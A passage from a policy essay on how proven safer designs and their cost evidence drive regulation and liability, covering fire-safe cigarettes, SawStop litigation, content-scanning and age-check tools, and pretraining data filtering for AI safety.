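New York then became a demonstration for other jurisdictions. Alpert and colleagues, at the Harvard School of Public Health, bought five popular brands in New York, California and Massachusetts. On average, 10 percent of the New York cigarettes burned to the end, compared with 99.8 percent of those from the other two states. One New York brand exceeded the state's limit, at 30 percent. Sales did not fall in the first five months, although convenience stores had warned of a 40 percent drop, and cigarettes cost no more in Albany than in Boston. Levels of five of 19 toxic compounds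 were slightly higher in New York brands, but the researchers thought this made no practical difference to an already poisonous product.

By 2011 all 50 states had adopted the test. Firefighters, burn charities and public health groups campaigned for the laws. In *Achieving fire-safe cigarette legislation through coalition-based legislative advocacy* (2010), Goldstein, Grant and colleagues credit such a coalition with winning a law even in a tobacco-producing state. By then Philip Morris had come to support a national standard, though not separate state laws.

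The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on cigarettes. NIST reports a 40 percent decline in New York's deaths from cigarette fires and an average decline of 30 percent in five other studies. But *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents*, an Australian study, cites research by Bonander and colleagues that found no significant effect on fire deaths across the 50 states.

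Price probably helps explain why cigarettes got a rule and saws did not, because researchers detected no price increase for smokers. Patents and hostile manufacturers cannot explain the difference by themselves, since the banded cigarette paper was patented too. Cigarette fires also kill neighbours and children, which makes it harder to argue that the choice should be left to the user. One willing state was enough to start the process for cigarettes. Gass tried a state legislature too, contributing more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California politicians, but the state's bill to require saw brakes failed.

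### Making a safer design count in court

A demonstrated device can also put pressure on companies when no regulator acts. Under American product-liability law, an injured person can sue a manufacturer over a defective design. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law published in 1998, treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states require plaintiffs to show that such an alternative existed, and a working device with a known price is strong evidence that it did.

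In April 2005, Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi bench saw that his employer, a flooring contractor, had bought for $179. He argued that the saw was defective because it lacked a brake like SawStop's. Gass testified that he had shown Ryobi the technology in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi replied that a brake would make a cheap, portable saw heavier and more expensive, and that wet wood could trigger the brake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It found him 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because it also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty.

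In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Judge Torruella. Under Massachusetts law, juries weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and its disadvantages to the consumer. No single factor decides the case, so Osorio could win even though a brake added cost and weight and no other major toolmaker used one. Massachusetts does not strictly require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, so a plaintiff with the same evidence might have a harder case in a state that does.

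Ryobi also argued that Osorio was attacking all cheap, light saws, which courts generally do not allow. Torruella answered that an attack of that kind offers no safer design, whereas both sides had spent hours of testimony on SawStop's. The demonstration therefore turned a complaint about a type of product into a comparison between two designs.

Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asks whether an inventor can "create a market for his product through expert testimony". The verdict did not create one, although the worry is fair, since Gass stood to gain if companies had to license his brake. The verdict bound only the parties, and manufacturers were still selling saws without brakes in 2023. Companies can treat an occasional award as a cost of business. If Trumka was right about their fears, liability may even have discouraged them from adopting the brake,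 because selling one safer saw would give plaintiffs evidence against the saws without it.

#### Chatbots

Before applying product-liability law to an AI chatbot, courts have to decide whether it is a product, because its output looks more like speech or a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations.

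That ruling made an argument like Osorio's possible, but Conway had to decide only whether the claims could go forward, not whether a safer design was feasible or what it would cost. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury in the case compared the app with an alternative.

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm. California law may help them, because once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would be harder to prove if someone had already published a safeguard whose drawbacks had been measured. But the parents must first show causation, and it is much harder to show that a different reply would have prevented a suicide than that a brake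 would have prevented a hand injury.

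## What the alternative costs, and who knows it

The CPSC's estimates of what a brake would add to the cost of making a saw varied more than threefold, but the variation hardly affected its conclusion because it expected the benefits to be much larger than the costs. When benefits and costs are closer, one reliable cost figure can determine whether a rule is worth having.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth 80 for each unit that companies sell. The regulator thinks compliance will cost either 40 or 140 per unit, with equal probability. The expected cost is

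0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 140 = 90

This is 10 more than the harm, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits does not act. If someone then proves that the cost is 40, the same rule produces a net gain of 40 per unit.

The rule breaks even at a 60 percent probability that the cost is low, so inconclusive evidence is enough if it raises the regulator's estimate from 50 percent to a little over 60.

A study can also be worth paying for when no one yet knows the cost. Half the time, the study would find a cost of 40 per unit and lead to a gain of 40. The other half, it would find a cost of 140, and the regulator would still do nothing. The study is therefore worth 20 per unit on average, or 20 million if companies sell a million units.

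Whether cost evidence changes the decision depends on the size of the harm:

| Harm per unit | Decision without new evidence | Effect of proving the cost is 40 | Effect of proving the cost is 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No rule | None | None |
| 80 | No rule | Regulator acts and gains 40 | None |
| 100 | Rule | None | Regulator drops the rule and avoids a loss of 40 |
| 150 | Rule | None | None |

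### Who gains from revealing a low cost

The companies that would have to comply usually know the most about what compliance would cost. Suppose it would cost each of them 40, but the regulator expects it to cost 90 and won't impose the rule at that cost. Then none of the companies has a reason to prove that the cost is only 40.

A company may want to disclose what compliance costs if its rivals would pay more. Suppose complying costs the company 40 per unit and its rivals 60. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises by 60, and the company earns an extra 20 on every unit it sells.

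Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that, unlike cutting prices to drive competitors out, it does not require a company to sell at a loss first, and the company gains even if its rivals stay in business. The strategy is profitable when it raises the price the company can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

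According to Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy standards. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought regulations could be used "to their competitive advantage". When the Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it also worried that requiring the efficiency level of the more efficient company might harm competition.

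Companies also have a reason not to innovate, since a breakthrough may lead the regulator to set a tougher standard. In Puller's model, where the regulator revises its standard after seeing what companies achieve, a monopolist invests too little in cheaper ways to comply. When several companies compete, each also has a reason to innovate, because the tougher standard would hurt its rivals more. This incentive can offset the first, but only if the companies act independently. The carmakers instead agreed with one another to delay exhaust controls.

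Suppliers have a simpler motive, since a rule brings them customers. In *The California Emission Experiment*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that Universal Oil Products gave EPA a price estimate in 1973. If only California required its catalysts, the company would produce a tenth as many and each would cost three or four times as much, raising the price of a converter from about $50 to between $150 and $200. The estimate suited both the company, which wanted a national market, and Nader, who wanted a national deadline. Still, it shows that a cost figure means little without the production volume. The 40 and the 140 in the example could be figures for the same device made in large and small numbers.

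Researchers at universities and independent institutes neither pay for compliance nor profit from it. This makes their figures easier to believe, but it also gives companies no commercial reason to fund their work. The public receives the 20 per unit that a study is worth, which is an argument for governments to fund it.

### Exceeding the rules as a signal

A company that would gain from a rule cannot prove that compliance is cheap by saying so, because it would say the same if compliance were expensive. Adopting the safer method before anyone requires it may be more convincing. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) works out when a government should believe such a signal.

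In his model, two firms sell the same product over two periods. They can use a dirty technology that harms other people, or a clean one that costs more. Both firms know whether the extra cost is low or high, but the government does not. One firm is more efficient with the clean technology, so its rival always pays more to use it. In the first period, the efficient firm chooses whether to adopt the clean technology voluntarily. The government sees the choice, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to require the clean technology in the second period.

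The efficient firm goes clean voluntarily only if four conditions hold:

- It gains from the rule even though its own costs rise.
- The rule benefits society if the clean technology is cheap and harms society if it is expensive.
- The government is pessimistic enough about the cost that it would not act without new evidence.
- The firm cares enough about profits after the rule takes effect.

Denicolò gives a numerical example. If each firm earns 100 per period when both use the dirty technology, the other profits in his example are:

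| Profit | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm, going clean alone in the first period | 100 | 56 |
| Efficient firm, after the rule | 156 | 127 |
| Rival, after the rule | 25 | 14 |

If the clean technology is cheap, the efficient firm loses nothing by adopting it early and gains 56 once the rule takes effect. If it is expensive, the firm gives up 44 at first to gain 27 later, which is worthwhile only if the second period counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the first, for example because it lasts longer. When the second period counts for less than that, only a firm with low costs adopts the technology early, so the government can tell from the firm's choice whether its costs are low.

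When the future counts for more, a firm with high costs may go clean too, in order to mislead the government. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the cost is really low:

probability of low cost = p ÷ (p + m(1 − p))

Here p is the government's initial probability that the cost is low, and m is how often a high-cost firm imitates a low-cost one. In the outcome Denicolò considers more reasonable, the high-cost firm imitates just often enough to leave the government undecided. With the initial probability of 50 percent and the 60 percent threshold from the worked example, m is two-thirds. The government then sometimes imposes a rule that costs more than it is worth. It can also fail to impose a worthwhile rule, because going clean alone may be too expensive even for a low-cost firm.

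Denicolò applies the model to the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its fuel standards on it. The industry's trade association strongly opposed the resulting rules of 1992, but Arco supported them. He cites Brown's case study, which found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards. This suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. His other example is DuPont, which held patents on CFC substitutes and broke with other producers in the mid-1980s to lobby for tighter limits.

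Neither case proves that the company was signalling, since both companies may have expected regulation anyway and prepared for it. Denicolò describes his conditions as restrictive, and he accepts that companies also exceed the rules to please customers or to head off stricter rules. A company's lobbying helps tell these motives apart, because a company that is signalling may campaign for a rule that a company trying to avoid regulation would not want.

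### How accurate cost forecasts have been

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments of what the rules cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. An earlier version of the paper (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), which covered 25 rules, generally counted a forecast as accurate if the later cost was within 25 percent of it.

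These figures are not enough to show that regulators exaggerate, because total cost depends on both the cost of removing each unit of pollution and the number of units removed. For rules from EPA and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, forecasts of unit cost were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. Forecasts of the number of units had larger errors. For example, some companies did not comply, which made a rule cheaper than expected but also less useful. Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

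Unexpected innovation explains some of the overestimates. Analysts expected scrubbers at power plants to remove 80 to 85 percent of sulphur dioxide, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. Officials had an estimate that limiting hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to 0.5 parts per million would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. When officials set that limit, farmers adapted and destroyed three cows. However, Harrington and colleagues also point out that industry protests often delay a rule, which gives companies time to find cheaper methods. If the rule had taken effect at once, the original forecast might have been closer.

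Requiring regulators to rely on demonstrated technology can inflate their cost forecasts. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that OSHA concentrated on conventional controls, partly because its assumptions had to stand up in court. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) describes a similar case at EPA. When the agency set its limit for arsenic in drinking water, its cost forecast left out an iron-based filter that was still in pilot trials, and many water systems later used it. EPA made the opposite mistake with cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses and farm waste. It expected large volumes at low cost, which producers never delivered.

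Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not say whether the agency's forecasts were generally too high or too low. For at least some of the companies covered, EPA probably overestimated unit costs under four rules and underestimated them under at least two. Under nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what EPA expected.

Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that even frequent overestimates do not prove bias. Suppose nine rules in ten cost 50 and the tenth costs 550. The average is 100, so a regulator that always forecasts 100 is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson compared forecast and later costs for 18 rules and found a slope of 0.95. A slope of 1 would mean no bias, and the difference was well within the margin of error. But the individual forecasts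 ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much. The sample is small and not random, but it suggests that inaccuracy is a bigger problem than bias, and that a regulator could realistically be unable to tell a cost of 40 from a cost of 140.

Industry forecasts have a worse record. Simpson cites a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that focused on industry estimates of the cost of 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. Regulators get much of their data from the same companies, which will object if an official estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high.

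### What to make of a company's evidence, or its silence

A company's own demonstration can be accurate and still mislead, because the company chose what to demonstrate. In 2002 Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta said was too dangerous for the environment. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) notes that Syngenta had once held the patent and been the product's only seller. Perlman also studied changes in US limits on pesticide residues in food between 1996 and 2015. According to Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, she found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after accounting for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. The danger they describe may be real, but they have less reason to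 report similar dangers in their more profitable products.

Suppose a company with a quarter of the market proves that it can prevent 80 of harm per unit at a cost of 40, but its rivals would have to pay 100. The average cost across the market is 85, so a rule requiring the method would cost more than the harm it prevents, even though the demonstration was honest. A regulator therefore needs to know what the method would cost everyone else, including any licence fees. It needs the same information when an AI developer has measured the cost of a safer training method only on its own models.

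Companies' silence about the cost of a safer method is weak evidence that the method is infeasible, because they may keep quiet whether it is cheap or expensive. If companies would reveal a low cost one time in four and never reveal a high one, a regulator who initially thought a low cost was 50 percent likely should lower that estimate only to 43 percent when they say nothing.

When the regulator will act unless somebody objects, a company's silence suggests that its cost is low. In the worked example, where the harm is 100, a company that really faces a cost of 140 has a strong reason to prove it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 put carmakers in a similar position when they asked for more time, though the EPA still needed subpoenas to get much of the evidence.

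## Technical feasibility in content moderation and age checks

Online platforms carry far more uploads and messages than people could review, so a law that requires platforms to find illegal material depends on what software can recognise. Lawmakers in Brussels, London and Canberra have all been able to cite working tools. But a tool's success at one task can be used as evidence that a harder task is feasible.

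### How the tools work

Hash matching can recognise only copies of images already identified as illegal. The best-known system is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It shrinks an image to a standard size, converts it to greyscale, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square. This produces a list of numbers called a hash. Software compares the hash with those of known abuse images and counts a close enough pair as a match, so it usually recognises resized or lightly edited copies.

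Fingerprinting applies the same idea to sound and video. With Content ID, which YouTube introduced in 2007, copyright owners supply reference files and YouTube checks every upload against them. The owner chooses whether YouTube blocks a matching video, tracks its audience or shares the advertising income from it.

To detect material that nobody has seen before, platforms need a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely an image or message is to involve harms such as child abuse or grooming. The operator sets a threshold for flagging. Lowering it catches more illegal material but also flags more innocent material.

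None of these tools works on a company's servers if messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender and recipient can read them. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted. Apple announced such a system for photos in August 2021. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from Apple's devices and made pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple said a second check on its servers would catch such collisions, but it paused the plan that September and dropped it in 2022.

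Age estimation is also a kind of classification. A model estimates a person's age from their face, voice or behaviour, without an identity document. A two-year error matters little for a 30-year-old but a great deal for someone close to the age limit.

### What a small error rate means at a billion messages a day

Suppose people send a billion messages a day and one in a million is illegal. A classifier catches 90 percent of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

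correct flags = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false flags = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The classifier labels 99.9 percent of messages correctly, yet only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If each flag took ten seconds to review, the company would need about 350 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A very large company could afford that, but its staff would open a million innocent private messages every day. For half the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall to just under one in a million.

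The result depends as much on whose messages the company scans as on the tool it uses. The table compares the same classifier used only on suspects' messages, of which one in 100 is illegal, with a hash matcher used on everyone's messages. It assumes that 600 of the 1,000 illegal messages contain known images, and that the matcher recognises 95 percent of those and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100 million.

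| Use | Messages | Illegal | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, everyone | 1 billion | 1,000 | 900 | About 1 million | 0.09% |
| Classifier, suspects only | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | About 10 | 90% |
| Hash matching, everyone | 1 billion | 1,000 | 570 | 10 | 98% |

Farid has put PhotoDNA's error rate at about one in 50 billion, which is much lower than the table assumes. The matcher's weakness is that it misses 430 illegal messages, most of them because the images are new. New images may show a child who is still being abused, which is the best argument for using classifiers despite their errors.

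The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, similarly warned the British regulator that accuracy thresholds that appear high would still produce millions of false positives at the volume of messages people send each day. Matching also depends on the list being accurate. Even a correct match can still be useless to the police. German federal police found that almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips they received from the American clearing house in 2024 concerned nothing criminal under German law. Not all of those were software errors, because laws differ between countries.

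### Article 17 and Content ID

In September 2016 the European Commission proposed that platforms storing large amounts of users' uploads should protect copyright through measures "such as the use of effective content recognition technologies". YouTube's Content ID had already been running for nine years. Officials relied on it, and the Commission's impact assessment discussed it along with Audible Magic, a company that sells fingerprinting to other platforms.

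Legislators removed the reference to recognition technology after protests against "upload filters". Under Article 17 of the directive the EU adopted in April 2019, a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that their owners have identified. The text states a principle, but when the EU's Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to the article in 2022, it reasoned that platforms with many uploads would have to use automatic recognition tools. It noted that the EU institutions could not name an alternative at the hearing. The existence of the technology therefore still helped determine what "best efforts" meant.

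Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Few other companies could match that, so Article 17 takes account of a platform's size and the cost of suitable tools. Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties, but these increase if the platform attracts more than 5 million visitors a month. Platforms without their own system can buy fingerprinting from a supplier such as Audible Magic, so the relevant cost for them is the supplier's price rather than what Google spent.

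Content ID showed that software can find a copied passage, but Article 17 also requires platforms to leave up lawful quotation, criticism and parody. That is harder, because a parody may contain the same passage as an infringing copy. In the first half of 2021, YouTube recorded about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of them but won about 60 percent of the disputes, which comes to more than 2 million mistaken claims. The true number could be higher, since some uploaders will not bother to dispute a mistaken claim.

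Germany's 2021 law dealt with part of this problem by presuming that certain short excerpts are lawful if the uploader combines them with other material and uses less than half of the work. For a film or song, the excerpt can be up to 15 seconds long. Software can measure the length of an excerpt much more easily than it can judge whether the excerpt is parody. Article 17 remains in force, and the directive calls for a Commission review no sooner than June 2026.

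### Hash matching in the British codes

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives platforms general duties to deal with illegal content and requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write codes of practice on how to meet them. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom must consider whether the measures in a code are proportionate and technically feasible. The first codes on illegal content, which came into force on 17 March 2025, recommend that certain services use hash matching to find known child abuse images in public content, and software to detect links to such material.

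Ofcom treats a company that follows the codes as complying with the Act. A company can use another method if it records how that method meets the duty, so the recommendation works like a design standard with an equivalence clause.

Ofcom's hash-matching measure is the closest parallel in online safety to the sequence in the four premises. Large platforms had used hash matching voluntarily for more than a decade, so it was clearly feasible, and a company can check its uploads against an existing list without developing anything. Ofcom still adjusted the measure for size. It covers high-risk file-sharing services of any size, but most other services only if they have more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain.

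Ofcom later decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent too, in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). The matching technique needs little change, but somebody has to build a new list of hashes. StopNCII, an existing service, lets victims create a hash on their own phones, so they do not have to send the picture to anyone.

In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed that providers assess for themselves whether sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased technology exists for a range of other harms, and use it if it does. Ofcom planned to announce its decision by autumn 2026. The measure would make companies look for working tools even though they may prefer not to find any.

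### The power to require "accredited technology"

The codes cannot recommend automated scanning of private messages, but section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* separately lets Ofcom order a particular company to use "accredited technology" against child abuse material in private or public communications. If no suitable technology exists, Ofcom can order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source it. This second option is technology-forcing, although Ofcom must take account of the state of the technology when it sets deadlines.

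#### The prototypes

In 2021, while Parliament was still considering what became the Act, the government ran a £555,000 competition for tools that could detect abuse images on encrypted services. Its press release, *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse*, promised innovations that would work "without breaking end-to-end encryption". Five projects won funding. The teams had five months, according to *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention Detection Tools in E2EE Environments*, a set of slides by May-Chahal, De Cristofaro and colleagues. Some of the work aimed to detect known images and some new ones, using hashes or AI. *Bugs still considered harmful*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes one prototype that used software on both the phone and the server to look for known photos and videos.

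The government asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate all five. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes this as the first independent public evaluation of its kind that the centre knew of. In REPHRAIN's later summary, the evaluators concluded that the confidentiality of users' communications "cannot be guaranteed" when software monitors content people intend to send privately. Shortly before the vote on the bill, REPHRAIN repeated that the technology it had assessed was not fit as a solution and urged Parliament to consider the evidence.

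WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023 the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy. The next day Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that more work was necessary but that government-funded research had shown it was possible. The prototypes had shown that software could scan messages on a phone, but not that it could keep the messages confidential while doing so, which was the purpose of the competition that produced them.

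The legal basis for Parkinson's assurance is weaker than it seemed. Ofcom notes that the Act does not require it to consider technical feasibility before issuing a notice, though Ofcom has committed to doing so in its guidance.

#### From prototype to accreditation

Ofcom could not begin considering products for accreditation until September 2026, almost three years after Parliament passed the Act. It consulted on accreditation from December 2024 to March 2025 and advised the government in May 2026. It then had to wait for the government to publish *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse).

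Under Ofcom's advice, a developer submits evidence about its product, including its false positive rate, and Ofcom or an outside body audits it. Ofcom decided against recommending independent performance tests, in which an assessor would run competing products on the same data. It added that if developers tested themselves on a required dataset, there would be no easy way to know whether they had done so honestly, which is an argument for independent tests. California's board in the 1960s also relied on suppliers' data, but it had an agreed driving cycle and planned to check the results itself.

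Ofcom accredits individual products rather than hash matching in general, and judges their accuracy without considering which service will use them. A product could therefore gain accreditation on evidence from unencrypted services, and Ofcom could later consider it for an encrypted one. As a safeguard, Ofcom must at that stage obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company, and weigh privacy, free expression and less intrusive measures. Ofcom wrote in May that suitable technology "may not currently exist" and that the regulator did not yet need to decide the question.

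Cost divides companies here too. Small developers told Ofcom that accreditation might be too expensive. Another respondent feared that an oligopoly of accredited suppliers could charge high prices and lock customers in, much as the CPSC's critics feared with SawStop. Newer suppliers worried that Ofcom would favour products already in wide use, and Ofcom changed some of its criteria so that test results can count for products that are not yet widely used.

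#### An objection that better software would not answer

Some critics reject the goal itself. *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), published on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, argues that the competition was "always intellectually dishonest". End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and recipient can know anything about a message, including whether it contains child abuse, so even a perfectly accurate scanner would break it by reporting to anyone else. Supporters of scanning define encryption more narrowly, as protection for a message while it travels, and by that definition scanning a message before it is sent leaves the encryption intact.

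The security objections are more practical. Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) lists the risks of scanning on devices, including attacks on personal data, reverse engineering and tampering with the database of illegal images. Anyone who could add entries to that database could make phones search for other material, such as political content. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would in effect end access to encrypted messaging in Britain and violate the rights to privacy and free expression.

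Supporters of scanning also have a serious case. Image matching on services without end-to-end encryption helps police find victims and stops pictures of their abuse from circulating for years. When a service adopts this encryption, its operator can no longer match images on its servers, and the children in those pictures never agreed to that tradeoff. Better evidence could narrow the dispute over how often scanners make mistakes or how easily someone could subvert them, but not the disagreement over whether private messages should be open to inspection at all.

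### The EU proposal on child abuse material

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, on the German news site Netzpolitik, that the original draft also covered encrypted messages, through client-side scanning.

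The Commission's impact assessment cited a different tool for each task. For known images, it cited PhotoDNA, which had a long record of use. For new images, it cited a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, that could find 80 percent of the illegal images in a dataset with 99.9 percent precision (the share of flags that are correct). For grooming, it cited a Microsoft tool with a reported accuracy of 88 percent.

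A precision figure applies only to the mix of material in the test. If half the images in a test set were illegal, those results would imply a false-flag rate of about 0.08 percent. On the billion messages in the earlier example, the same classifier would produce 800 correct flags and about 800,000 false ones, so its precision would fall from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent. A regulator therefore needs to know the false-flag rate on ordinary traffic before it can use such a demonstration.

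Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and the member states did too after years of negotiation. Parliament's negotiators now insist that any search target individual users, have a judge's approval, and look only for known material. Those limits fit the evidence well, since they apply the most reliable tool to the people most likely to be sending illegal images. But the negotiators' main reason is legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court.

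A temporary exemption from EU privacy law has let companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages for child sexual abuse material. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, argued that voluntary detection helps identify victims, supports investigations and limits the spread of the material. The exemption does not cover encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

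Negotiators had still not agreed on a permanent law in early December 2026. The sixth round of political talks, in late September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). The Council and Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament wants compulsory but targeted orders. The Irish presidency of the Council hopes to finish on 8 December. It has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning after all. Four and a half years of argument have changed who may search whose messages, and on what legal basis, much more than they have changed opinions of the software.

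### Australia's age limit

In August 2023 the Australian government declined to make pornography sites check their visitors' ages. It said that every available method had problems with privacy, security or effectiveness, and that a decision to mandate such checks was "not ready to be taken". Harold Kennedy had reasoned similarly in 1953. In May 2024 the government set aside A$6.5 million for a trial of age-checking technology.

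In November 2024, Parliament passed a law barring under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The government chose a contractor for the trial that same month, so politicians could cite the trial when they voted, but not its findings. The final report came out around the start of September 2025, before the law took effect on 10 December, so the findings could still guide how platforms complied.

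The contractor, a British testing company called the Age Check Certification Scheme, examined products from 48 suppliers. It concluded that companies could check ages in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", though no single method suited every use. In early tests on school pupils, face scans came within 18 months of a pupil's real age about 85 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a child of ten from an adult of 25, but not a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is the distinction this law draws. Platforms can use a face scan to clear people who look well over the limit and ask the rest for other evidence. However, many 16-year-olds, who are among the most likely to need that evidence, do not have a driving licence or a bank card.

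Australia's Parliament wrote a general principle into law instead of a fixed limit on errors, which would have needed the results of the age-check trial first. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and cannot make government identity documents the only way to prove age. By mid-January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which shows that they could act at scale but not how many under-16s kept an account or opened a new one.

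More than 140 academics and other experts told the government in October 2024 that a ban was too blunt, an objection that a more accurate face scan would not have met. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese compared the age limit to the one for alcohol, which remains worthwhile even though some teenagers get round it. On this reasoning, the law can require an age check even if it does not work very well.

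Britain is following a similar course. In June 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to children. In *June progress statement*, a letter to Ofcom's leaders, Kendall (2026) justified urgent action by citing the "overwhelming" public response to a consultation, which received more than 116,000 submissions.

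## What safer training methods have been shown to do, and at what cost

PhotoDNA and Content ID had run on large platforms for years before legislators cited them, but safer ways of training AI models have mostly been tested in experiments, on models far smaller than frontier models. Researchers have still measured the benefits and drawbacks of several of these methods. The evidence is fairly good for methods that make a model harder to misuse, and much more limited for methods meant to make a model's own aims safer.

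Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. That matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download and change.

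### Filtering dangerous material from training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of a model from the start. They worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University.

The filter has two steps. A program searches each document for technical terms from a list and lets through any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92 percent. A small classifier then identifies which of the remaining documents are dangerous. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged, 8.4 percent of all documents, because they would rather lose harmless text than miss something dangerous.

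They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On the harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

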